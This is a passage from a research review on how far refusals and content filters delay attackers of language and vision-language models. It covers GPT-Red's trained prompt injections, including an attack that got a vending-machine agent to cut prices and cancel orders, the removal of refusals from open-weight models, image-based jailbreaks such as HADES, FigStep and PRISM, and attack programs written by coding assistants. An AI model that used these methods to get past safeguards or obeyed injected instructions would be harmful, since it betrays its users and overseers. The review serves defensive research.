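Using only attacker models that comply avoids the problem of missing attacks but introduces another bias. Rahman and colleagues call this the most significant limit on how far their results generalise, because a more capable attacker might do better than the Qwen-3 models they had to use. They could have trained another model not to refuse, but they lacked time and think such work belongs in controlled settings with restricted access. Real attackers have no reason to be so careful, so in this respect refusals restrict conscientious outside researchers more than attackers. A target that passes the researchers' tests may therefore never have been tested against a strong attacker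 model that doesn't refuse.

### How developers get round refusals in their own tests

Companies that make closed models can train their own attacker, so they don't need to find a model that will comply. OpenAI has internal "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used one as the attacker in their early experiments at the company. For the final system, described in July 2026, they trained GPT-5.5 specifically to attack.

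GPT-Red mostly writes *prompt injections*, which are instructions placed in material such as an email, web page or file so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's wishes. In training, the researchers gave it a goal, such as getting an agent to send out private data, and let it test drafts on the target before submitting a final version. To keep the exercise realistic, they let it change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules, and rejected attacks earned no reward.

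OpenAI trained the defending models at the same time as the attacker, GPT-Red, and rewarded them for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task. Liu and colleagues had used one model for both roles, but OpenAI used separate models, which should prevent the defenders' training in caution from making the attacker refuse. The researchers also found that an attacker trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders. The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented safety training run.

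A comparison of GPT-Red with human attackers used scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, given instructions but no special training, roughly matched the human attackers when it had to submit an attack without testing it. It did better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did best. On ten further tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued.

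The researchers also set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and had trained models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. The attacks that people had written for the original competition all failed against GPT-5.6, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success. These human attacks are the more independent test, because GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red. In entire categories of tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, so the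 improvement only partly carried over to new situations.

GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations and on jailbreaks for forbidden content, which most of the other studies tested. Its success with prompt injection therefore doesn't show that it would be as good at getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

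The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also some of the best recent evidence on whether a frontier model will write attacks. GPT-5.5 wrote working ones even though it was not a helpful-only model and had no special training as an attacker. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and classifiers or account rules might block an outside customer who made the same requests. GPT-5.5 may also have been more likely to accept this task because a prompt injection can be ordinary-looking text that doesn't mention a weapon or a drug. Published refusal rates come mainly from older or smaller models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, so it is unclear how often the newest frontier models would refuse to write a jailbreak for an outside user.

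## How much does an attacker lose by switching to an unfiltered model?

An attacker who switches to a good unfiltered model probably loses only part of their success rate, and regains it when an open-weight model as capable as the filtered one comes out, often a few months later. The size of the loss depends on how much the attacking model's ability affects the success rate and how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Researchers have measured these two factors on different scales, so combining their results takes some guesswork.

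### The capability-gap curve

The main evidence on attacking ability comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and had them attack other models in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They used four attack methods and the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. With refusals removed, a low success rate suggests that the attacking model lacked ability rather than that it refused to attack.

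The measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in subjects from law to physics. An attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on this test. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve. It was high for attackers much more able than the target, and dropped steeply as the attacker's ability fell to the target's level and below.

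To describe the curve, the researchers first convert each test score to a *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A score *x* becomes ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). This conversion stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, which makes sense because the second improvement halves the number of mistakes. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

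*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*),

which is negative when the target is more able. The predicted attack success rate is then

1 / (1 + e^−(*kδ* + *b*)),

with fitted values of *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The value of *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally able, and *k* sets how quickly the rate changes as they move apart.

For a target that scores 80%, the formula gives these rates:

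| Attacker's score | Gap (*δ*) | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.39 | 4% |
| 60% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 70% | −0.54 | 15% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

Suppose an attacker wants to use a helper that scores 80%, but it always refuses, and the best unfiltered model scores 70%. Having to switch cuts the attacker's success rate from 31% to 15%. If the better helper refused only a quarter of the time, and the attacker switched after each refusal, the loss would be a quarter as large, or 4 percentage points.

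The rates already allow for up to 25 tries at each harmful request, so a better helper keeps some of its advantage even when the attacker can retry that many times. With more tries, the weaker helper can catch up. If tries were independent, it would need about 57 to match what the better helper achieves in 25. An automated attacker could easily send the extra 32, unless the company running the target model suspends the account first.

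The rate for the better helper has to be estimated from a curve fitted only to open-weight attackers, because outsiders can't remove a closed model's refusals as Panfilov's group did with open models. A closed model with the same test score might be a better or worse attacker than the curve predicts.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* first appeared in 2025. Its February 2026 revision, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR, uses "trends" instead of "laws" in the title. "Trends" is a better word because the researchers also fitted the curve to each target separately and found some clear exceptions.

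### What removing the refusals costs

Further training on a small set of examples was enough to remove the refusals. No model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, changed by more than 4 points, but scores on a test of instruction following fell by up to 18 points.

A 4-point loss would matter only slightly. If a model's score fell from 70% to 66%, its predicted success against a target that scores 70% would drop from 31% to 25%. The loss in following instructions may matter more, because an attacking model has to stay in its role, write in the required format and keep track of its goal over several turns. But the models in the study had already had this training, so the curve includes any harm the training did to them as attackers.

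Refusals also did little to hold up the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) when it tested the hacking skills of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), but the testers completed their evaluation without much trouble. An attacker may not even need to alter the weights. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a test by the network company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) got eight open-weight models to misbehave in between 26% and 93% of multi-turn attacks.

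Switching can also save money. One of AISI's longer tests cost about $85 to run with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the test about 70 times with DeepSeek for the price of one run with Claude. However, DeepSeek got less far in each run, and repeated attempts add little if they all stall at the same difficult step. Cheap attempts are more useful for jailbreaks, where a slightly different prompt may work. These prices are for using the models as an online service. A person who wants to run a large model privately has to pay for suitable hardware.

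### Can open-weight models keep their refusals?

Developers want to release models whose refusals survive further training by strangers. This is much harder than making a model refuse. The attacker has a complete copy, can train it in any way for as long as the budget lasts, and can start again from the original after a failure. One person who succeeds can share the altered copy with everyone else.

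Research up to 2026 has not found a way to prevent people from removing a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues found that protective techniques only make removal take more work. AISI writes that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. It recommends combining methods used in training, testing and decisions about access, but says that no current approach guarantees safety.

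Leaving dangerous material out of the training data does little to prevent these attacks, because writing persuasive prompts takes only general skill with language. Panfilov and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro tended to be more successful attackers, and they urge companies to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Measuring these traits seems feasible, but if a developer weakened them in an open-weight model, someone could train them back in.

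Developers also differ in how hard they try to prevent malicious retraining. Chang and colleagues note that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make it less likely, while the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security.

This unevenness matters because an attacker can choose among open-weight models as well as closed ones. If one open model resisted tampering perfectly, the attacker would use the best of the others. In December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind the frontier. Tamper-proofing only Ergo would therefore not set most attackers back, since Kimi is better. If Kimi were the only tamper-proof model, they would be set back by at most three months, and by less if another Chinese model came between the two.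 Resistance to tampering would become a serious obstacle only if every developer near the frontier adopted it.

### How far open-weight models lag

The figures for Kimi and Ergo come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that places models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days since the closed model's release. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 led with 368. Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

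When Kimi's weights came out on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends partly on the measurement date. An attacker who needs a tool just after a major open release is better off than one who needs it just before.

The lag of open models behind the leading ones varies, but the research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general ability. It likens the difference to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, so the gap on this index has not been closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need.

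Cybersecurity skills seem to take longer to reach open-weight models. On 70 short tasks run by AISI, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks by themselves. In one of these tests, a 32-step attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the long tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

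In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported Epoch AI's result for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The estimates compare as follows:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
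| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after both cybersecurity estimates, so the lag there may have changed.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Some developers of open-weight models may train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. If so, public tests understate the lag, and an attacker who switches to an open-weight model for an unusual task will lose more capability than those tests suggest.

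No benchmark measures how far open-weight models lag in writing jailbreaks. Most of that skill is persuasion, so it is probably closer to general ability than to hacking, and a lag of three or four months seems a better guess than six or seven. The longer lag is more relevant when the attacker needs the model to write a program.

### What it means to buy months

A filter on the best closed model can delay an attack until open-weight models catch up. Suppose a closed model released in September could write prompts that jailbreak a certain chatbot, but refuses to. If open-weight models are three months behind, an attacker can download an equally capable one in December. If the chatbot's company has changed nothing by then, the attack will work as well as it would have in September.

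The delay helps defenders only if they use it to prepare. AISI describes the cybersecurity lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools without the safeguards. A company that runs a target model can do the same by attacking the target with its own strongest model and training the target on the results, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score with private models before they released anything, so such companies may have more time for testing than the lag suggests.

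A hypothetical example combines the lag with the curve to estimate how much success the attacker loses. Suppose the best closed model and the target both score 85% on MMLU-Pro, and the best closed models of three and six months ago scored 83% and 81%. If the best closed model didn't refuse, an attacker using it would succeed on 31% of harmful requests. With an unfiltered model, the attacker would succeed on 26% if the model were three months behind and 22% if it were six months behind. If tries were independent, the attacker could make up for the three-month lag with about 31 tries instead of 25, and for the six-month lag with about 38.

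Those losses are small, but they depend on the invented scores. If models had improved twice as much in three months, the loss would roughly double. Raschka and Epoch AI also don't measure the lag in MMLU-Pro scores, so the calculation mixes two kinds of measurement. Still, the curve would predict a large loss only if a model a few months behind scored much lower on MMLU-Pro.

A filter on a closed model does not delay an attacker whose task an open-weight model can already do. Mozilla finds that both kinds of model can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, while closed models do better on longer ones. Writing a jailbreak prompt rarely takes a person eight hours. Even in cybersecurity, where the lag is longest, a model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 write working attacks on six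 releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### If the lag changes

The argument that filters delay attackers assumes that downloadable models will keep lagging behind closed ones. If the lag fell from six months to three over a year, attackers' tools would make fifteen months of progress in that year. If the lag disappeared, an attacker could always download a model as good as the one that refused, and the refusal would only force them to switch. If developers stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow with every new closed model, and filters would become more valuable.

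Forecasts of the lag have a poor record so far. In *Prediction*, a June post on an AI company's blog, Dborin (2026) extended a straight-line trend in one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

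The lag can also change quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open-weight models, puts it at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and at two to three and a half months by mid-2026. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, compared with four to seven in July 2026. It declined to predict that the lag would keep shrinking, because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen, and open-weight models had not yet matched them.

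However, Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the lag would disappear. But open-weight developers can partly copy what others have already shown to work, and copying gets harder as they near the frontier, so their faster growth may not last once they catch up.

Government decisions could also change the lag. Mozilla's September edition mentions that the US government had recently debated banning open weights but decided against it. A US ban would not have removed the models already in circulation, the strongest of which came from China.

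### Targets improve too

How long a filter delays an attacker also depends on whether the target improves. Its developer will normally replace it with a better model, and the curve predicts that the same attacking model then succeeds less often. An attacking model that scores 70% succeeds 31% of the time against a target that also scores 70%, but only 15% of the time against one that scores 80%. To get back to 31%, the attacker needs a model that also scores 80%.

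So if open-weight models and targets improve at the same pace, waiting doesn't help the attacker, and the three-month delay becomes a permanent handicap against any target that stays up to date. But many targets don't stay up to date. A business may keep an older model in its customer service system for years because it is cheap and works well enough, and every new open-weight release makes that system easier to attack. Panfilov and colleagues conclude both that attackers of fixed ability, including people, may become ineffective against future models and that better open-weight models increase the risk to systems already in use.

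Both ability and safety training can protect a target. Some early Llama models, which had heavy safety training, were harder to jailbreak than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted. In the formula, this is like lowering *b*. If safety training lowered *b* by 1, an equally able attacker would succeed 14% of the time instead of 31%. That is about as much protection as forcing the attacker to switch from a model that scores 80% to one that scores 70%. The target's developer can provide it without help from any other company. The differences between targets in Hagendorff and colleagues' study also seem too large for ability alone to explain.

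### Test scores and skill at attack

MMLU-Pro is only a rough proxy for attacking skill. It consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas an attacker has to hold a conversation, notice why the target refused and think of a better approach. Qwen3 235B, for example, was a poor attacker despite its size. The test also becomes less informative as models approach full marks, because a few faulty questions can then shift the logit of the score as much as a real difference in ability. This is a problem here because the newest models matter most.

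Special training can further separate a model's skill at attacking from its general ability, as it did for GPT-Red. Hardly any attacker could afford the computing power that OpenAI used, but one person can train an open-weight model to attack, as Owiredu-Ashley did. An attacker who does this might lose less by switching than the curve predicts, or even do better than someone using a more able closed model without special training. The curve was fitted to general-purpose models, so it can't predict how much such training could achieve on a small budget.

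## Do image generators' filters limit attacks on models that interpret images and voices?

Image generators' filters probably do little to protect vision-language models. Commercial generators block many requests for openly harmful pictures, but attackers can use pictures that look harmless or that can be made without a generator. Filters on voice-cloning tools could do more, because these tools can check whether speakers have agreed to have their voices cloned, though many tools have not done so.

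### Why a picture can weaken a refusal

A vision-language model is usually a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder turns a picture into numbers, and another layer converts them into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model has often learned to refuse harmful text requests before its developer attaches the encoder, so a request that arrives partly as a picture may not resemble anything it learned to refuse.

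In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how pictures affect models' answers to 750 harmful instructions on subjects such as violence and theft. They gave each model the instructions alone, with a blank picture, and with a related harmful photograph. The open-weight model LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26% of the instructions alone, 54% with the blank picture and 68% with the photograph. For Google's Gemini Pro Vision, the rates were 0%, 23% and 31%. GPT-4V's rates hardly changed, at 5%, 4% and 7%.

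Researchers later looked for the cause inside the models. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that adding an image moves a model's internal state away from refusal and towards the state seen in successful jailbreaks. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) finds that models tend to be less safe when they represent images very differently from text, and that this difference arises early in training.

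A picture can also make a model stricter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a blank image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests. They tested 17 open-weight models, some with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed the models' willingness to refuse in 17 settings, making them stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect.

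To separate caution from good judgement, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory. If a model refuses a share *H* of the harmful requests and a share *F* of the harmless ones, its refusal threshold is

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher *c* means that the model refuses less. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, the blank image cut *H* from 61.8% to 29.3% and *F* from 20.9% to 4.8%, which raises *c* from 0.25 to 1.10. The model became more willing to answer everything. Qwen3-VL-2B went the other way, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. An attacker can find out by trial which kind of model the target is, and no image filter would object to a blank picture.

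Written safety instructions also work less well when the harmful request is in an image. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three models with such instructions on 100 harmful requests, presented once as ordinary text and once as text drawn in an image. Attack success rates were higher with images, rising from 0% to 51.5% on LLaVA-CoT, from 2% to 21% on MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% on R1-OneVision.

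### HADES, an attack from 2024

Li and colleagues used their findings to build an attack called HADES. It moves the harmful keyword from the text into a picture and adds a generated picture of the subject. For open-weight targets, it also adds an image computed from the target's parameters. The attack success rate was the share of the 750 instructions that led to an answer a judge model classified as harmful. It averaged 90.26% on LLaVA-1.5, 71.60% on Gemini Pro Vision and 15.07% on GPT-4V.

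The LLaVA-1.5 figure includes the computed image, which an attacker can't make in this way for a closed model. Without that image, the success rate was 78.53%. The generated picture added about 20 percentage points to the success rate on both LLaVA-1.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, and 12 on GPT-4V. A filter that blocked the generated picture would have weakened the attack considerably.

But the pictures came from PixArt-α, an open-weight image generator, so no company could refuse to generate them. ChatGPT wrote the first description of each picture, and GPT-4 revised it over up to five rounds to make the picture more harmful. OpenAI's filters on these language models could have blocked the requests, but evidently didn't block enough of them to stop the attack.

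HADES has since become much less effective. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested it on six newer models and counted a success if any of five tries drew a full harmful answer. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.2, 9% to Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% to Gemini 3 Flash and 32% to the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B. This improvement came from the models' developers, since restrictions on image generators could not have made the models better at refusing.

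### What commercial image generators refuse

The best measurements of refusals by commercial image generators come from *DMN* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that sends the target several pictures at once. The paper points out that earlier attacks requested pictures so directly that a modern generator could easily refuse. It compares the wording of two earlier methods, HADES and QRA, with its own on OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Nano Banana. The table gives the share of picture requests that each generator completed on the first try. The ranges cover two collections of harmful requests.

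| Method that worded the request | GPT Image 1 | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| HADES | 8–40% | 8–29% |
| QRA | 34–44% | 50–51% |
| DMN | 93–97% | 93–96% |

About half to nine-tenths of the bluntly worded requests failed, compared with fewer than 7% of the reworded ones. The filters therefore give much less protection against someone who describes the picture carefully.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much the pictures helped the attack. They tested 500 harmful requests on ten target models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was harmful. When the pictures contained only drawn text, the attack succeeded on 51.58% of requests on average, although they report 48.44% for the same setup elsewhere in the paper. Adding generated pictures and written descriptions that matched them raised the rate to 79.40%. Then adding an unrelated puzzle to distract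 the target model raised it to 89.32%.

The generated pictures therefore added at most about 28 points to the attack's success rate, because the written descriptions may have supplied some of the gain. If an attacker carried on without pictures after each refusal, the filters would lower the success rate by roughly 14 to 20 points with the blunt wording and about 1 point with the new wording. Even if the generator refused every request, the attack would still work about half the time.

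An attacker who insists on a gruesome picture can also switch generators. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models, including community versions altered to bypass content restrictions. Raters reviewed 1,500 of the resulting images and found harmful content in 89.2% of those made from requests for gore and 47.6% of those made from requests for sexually explicit content.

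### Does the choice of generator matter?

Switching generators would make an attacker less successful if the replacement produced less useful pictures. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), the report of a competition to jailbreak vision-language models, compares four generators. The two commercial ones, DALL-E 3 and gpt-image-1, led to more successful attacks than the open Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL because their pictures were clearer. This is evidence that quality matters, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, so its age probably explains part of the difference. Newer open generators produce much better pictures.

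In *PRISM*, Zou, Ying and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of image generator made little difference to their attack, which succeeded on between 59% and 65% of requests to GPT-4o with each generator they used. The attack uses pictures of simple scenes that the target model only has to recognise, so beyond a certain point, better pictures may not make it more successful.

A controlled experiment suggests that the subject of the generated picture often matters little too. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) kept 313 harmful instructions the same and changed only the pictures around them. When they replaced scenes generated for a particular request with scenes generated for other requests, the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by about 12 points. It did not change significantly on the other four main targets, which included GPT-4o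 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the test could have missed effects smaller than 6 to 10 points.

The attack on GPT-4o also worked without generated scenes. Attack images that combined drawn text with relevant generated scenes succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 31% when unrelated ordinary photographs replaced the scenes and 24% when random noise did. Each request was answered only once, so these small differences mean little. But nothing in the results suggests that a refusal by an image generator would have protected GPT-4o from this attack.

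The pictures must help the attack succeed, since the same harmful requests succeeded only 1.3% of the time as plain text and never with a harmless, unrelated picture attached. The attack seems to work because of how it puts the request into the image, and doing that requires only simple layout software.

### Pictures with nothing to refuse

PRISM is hard for a filter to stop because each picture it uses is harmless by itself. The harmful meaning appears only when the target model follows written instructions to connect the pictures. A generator that refused such pictures would also have to refuse many ordinary ones. Against each of three small open-weight models, the attack succeeded on 91% or 92% of the requests in a standard collection.

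Azulay and colleagues tested pictures in which the scene implies a harmful object without showing it. They made these with a commercial generator, REVE, and compared them with a written version of the same idea. With five tries allowed, the results varied greatly by target:

| Target | With pictures | With text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 19.0% |
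| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 58.8% |

An image generator's filter has one chance to stop this method, because the method starts from a draft that openly shows the harmful object. But if the generator refused the draft, an attacker could use the written version, which worked better against three of these four models. In another test, which hid the request in riddles, text worked better than pictures against all five models tested with both.

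Pictures helped attacks more when they carried a coded message made of symbols. These attacks succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for a similar code in text, but the two versions did about equally well on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ordinary drawing software can produce the symbols, so an image generator's refusal may not be an obstacle here either.

### Text drawn as a picture

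Image generators' filters can't block the simplest attacks, because these need only a picture of text, which anyone can make with a word processor. *FigStep*, the best-known example, presents the harmful request this way.

Whether a picture of text works as an attack depends almost entirely on the target model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-4o, 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73% against the open-weight GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Azulay and colleagues, who allowed five tries, measured success rates of 3.8% against GPT-5.2 and 45.9% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack may therefore fail against a company's stronger models but work against its cheaper ones.

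The figures also depend on the requests. Xu and colleagues report 19.8% for GPT-4o, while Chen's group found zero. Xu's requests include questions about law, money and health, some of which are not very harmful, and the two groups used different judges. Neither result is strong evidence of how often FigStep would extract something dangerous.

*Pushing the Limits of Safety* describes competitors who drew their requests as flowcharts, which they produced in bulk with ordinary diagram software. One team's flowcharts, together with a written prompt, succeeded on all 150 requests to Qwen2-VL-7B and 148 of 150 to InternVL2-8B. Attackers can therefore get very high success rates on weak targets without an image generator. Both targets were small models from 2024, so these results don't show that flowcharts would defeat a current commercial model.

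### Faces and voices at identity checks

Banks and other companies use AI models to check identities remotely. One model may compare a customer's face with the photograph on a document, while another compares their voice with an earlier recording. Other checks test whether a live person is present. To fool these models, an attacker needs a convincing likeness rather than a picture that changes how a chatbot responds.

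Voice-cloning companies generally require users to have the speaker's permission. Some only ask the user to tick a box. Stricter ones require the speaker to record a set statement, which they compare with the voice to be cloned. The American non-profit Consumer Reports assessed six cloning products in early 2025. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical check on consent, and the testers could clone a voice from publicly available audio. Descript and Resemble AI had made this harder.

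A consent rule has an advantage over most filters because the tool's maker can enforce it without knowing where the recording will go. People who impersonate someone else to a bank almost never have that person's permission. A tool that reliably checked consent would block most of these impersonations, even if its maker knew nothing about the bank's systems.

The consent rule has limits, though. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at *Vice*, used ElevenLabs to clone his own voice and got through the voice check on his own account at Lloyds Bank. The rule would rightly have allowed this because the voice was his, but his test showed that a commercial clone could fool a real voice check. The rule also wouldn't stop a fraudster from generating a face that belongs to nobody and using it to open an account under an invented name.

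People can also avoid one company's strict rules by using other tools. In 2025, Resemble AI, one of the two companies with stronger checks, released Chatterbox, an open-weight voice-cloning model that people can use without passing the checks on the company's own service.

Reports of fraud often describe a fake voice or face without identifying the program that made it, so it's hard to tell how many fraudsters use tools with filters. One known supplier was OnlyFake, an underground site that sold pictures of forged identity documents for $15. In February 2024, a reporter for the news site 404 Media described using one of these pictures to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. OnlyFake's operators had no reason to refuse requests for forgeries, since selling them was the site's purpose. The case shows that fraudsters don't have to rely on mainstream generators, though it can't show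 how common such services are.

### When can a filter recognise the purpose?

Mainstream generators rarely refuse even when the purpose of a picture is fairly clear. For *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for pictures whose harm comes from how they are used, such as forged credentials, fake records and imitation login pages. At least four of five reviewers approved each request, and their criteria included a clear harmful objective. Eleven image generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. The strictest, GPT Image 2, refused 5.38%.

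Software that checks finished pictures also missed most of the harmful ones. Five existing safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 harmful images from the study. These detectors mainly look for content such as nudity and violence, which a forged bank record doesn't contain.

Better detection seems possible. Zhu and colleagues had general-purpose models check separately whether a picture contained the relevant content, whether that content was harmful and whether the design supported the harmful use. These checks caught 80% to 91% of the same images and raised no false alarms on 200 harmless ones. Detection would be harder in real use, because attackers would adapt and harmless pictures would vary far more. Zhu and colleagues also scored how useful the pictures appeared, but did not test whether a forged document would pass an identity check.

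Those checks work because a forged document shows signs of its purpose. With a blank image or an ordinary street scene, the role in an attack becomes visible only when somebody sends the image to the target with a particular request. The company that runs the target sees that request, but the image generator's company does not.

Filters at the target can check all of an attack's pictures and text together. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 to do this for DMN attacks before they reached the target, which reduced average success from 89.32% to 28.86%. The filter also blocked 2.5% of 200 ordinary tasks involving several images. An existing image safety filter in the same position reduced success only to 78.46%. Filters can also check the target's answer, which is plain text even when the request was a puzzle made of pictures. Azulay and colleagues found that a small classifier applied to the answers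 flagged most of the successful attacks that used coded symbols, and rarely flagged refusals.

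## Do coding assistants' filters limit attacks that are programs?

Coding assistants' filters seem to do little to limit attacks that are programs. Commercial assistants wrote the attack programs in the best-known experiments, and where researchers compared several assistants, an open-weight one did as well as the best closed one. The filters do interfere with ordinary security work, so developers have started to give approved users more freedom.

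### Writing a program instead of a prompt

*Claudini* distinguishes asking a language model for a jailbreak prompt from asking it for a program that searches for one. An assistant that writes such a program may never see the prompt that works.

A filter has less to recognise in a request for a program that searches for attacks, because it can look like any other request to improve numerical software. Someone who wants a jailbreak prompt usually has to state the harmful goal. In one of *Claudini*'s experiments, coding agents practised on a harmless task, making small models output random sequences of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models work with. The resulting programs were also good at prompt injection against a model that the agents had never practised on.

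The attacker also needs the assistant's help for less time. With 100 harmful goals, someone who relies on a prompt-writing model needs its help at least 100 times, and it can refuse each time. A finished program can work through all 100 goals without the assistant, and it keeps running after the company closes the attacker's account. Developing a good program takes a while, though. *Claudini*'s agents typically went through about 100 versions in a run, so a company that monitors whole sessions would have many chances to notice what the attacker was doing, but it would then have to tell the attacker apart from researchers doing the same work.

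### Breaking published defences

In 2023, Carlini had GPT-4 write the code for his attack on AI-Guardian, a defence that had just appeared at a leading computer security conference. AI-Guardian protects an image classifier by making a secret change to each image before the classifier sees it. The attack recovered the secret, and the classifier's robustness fell from the claimed 98% to 8%. AI-Guardian's designers acknowledged that the attack worked.

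This was a fairly easy case. Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because he considered it obviously insecure, and he sometimes fixed bugs by hand when that was quicker than asking GPT-4. GPT-4's compliance is more relevant here than the difficulty of the task. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks on language models, but when Carlini asked for programs to break a security defence, it wrote them. The two researchers worded their requests differently and may have used different versions of GPT-4, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Carlini's experiments also used pictures of handwritten digits, which a filter would have no reason to block.

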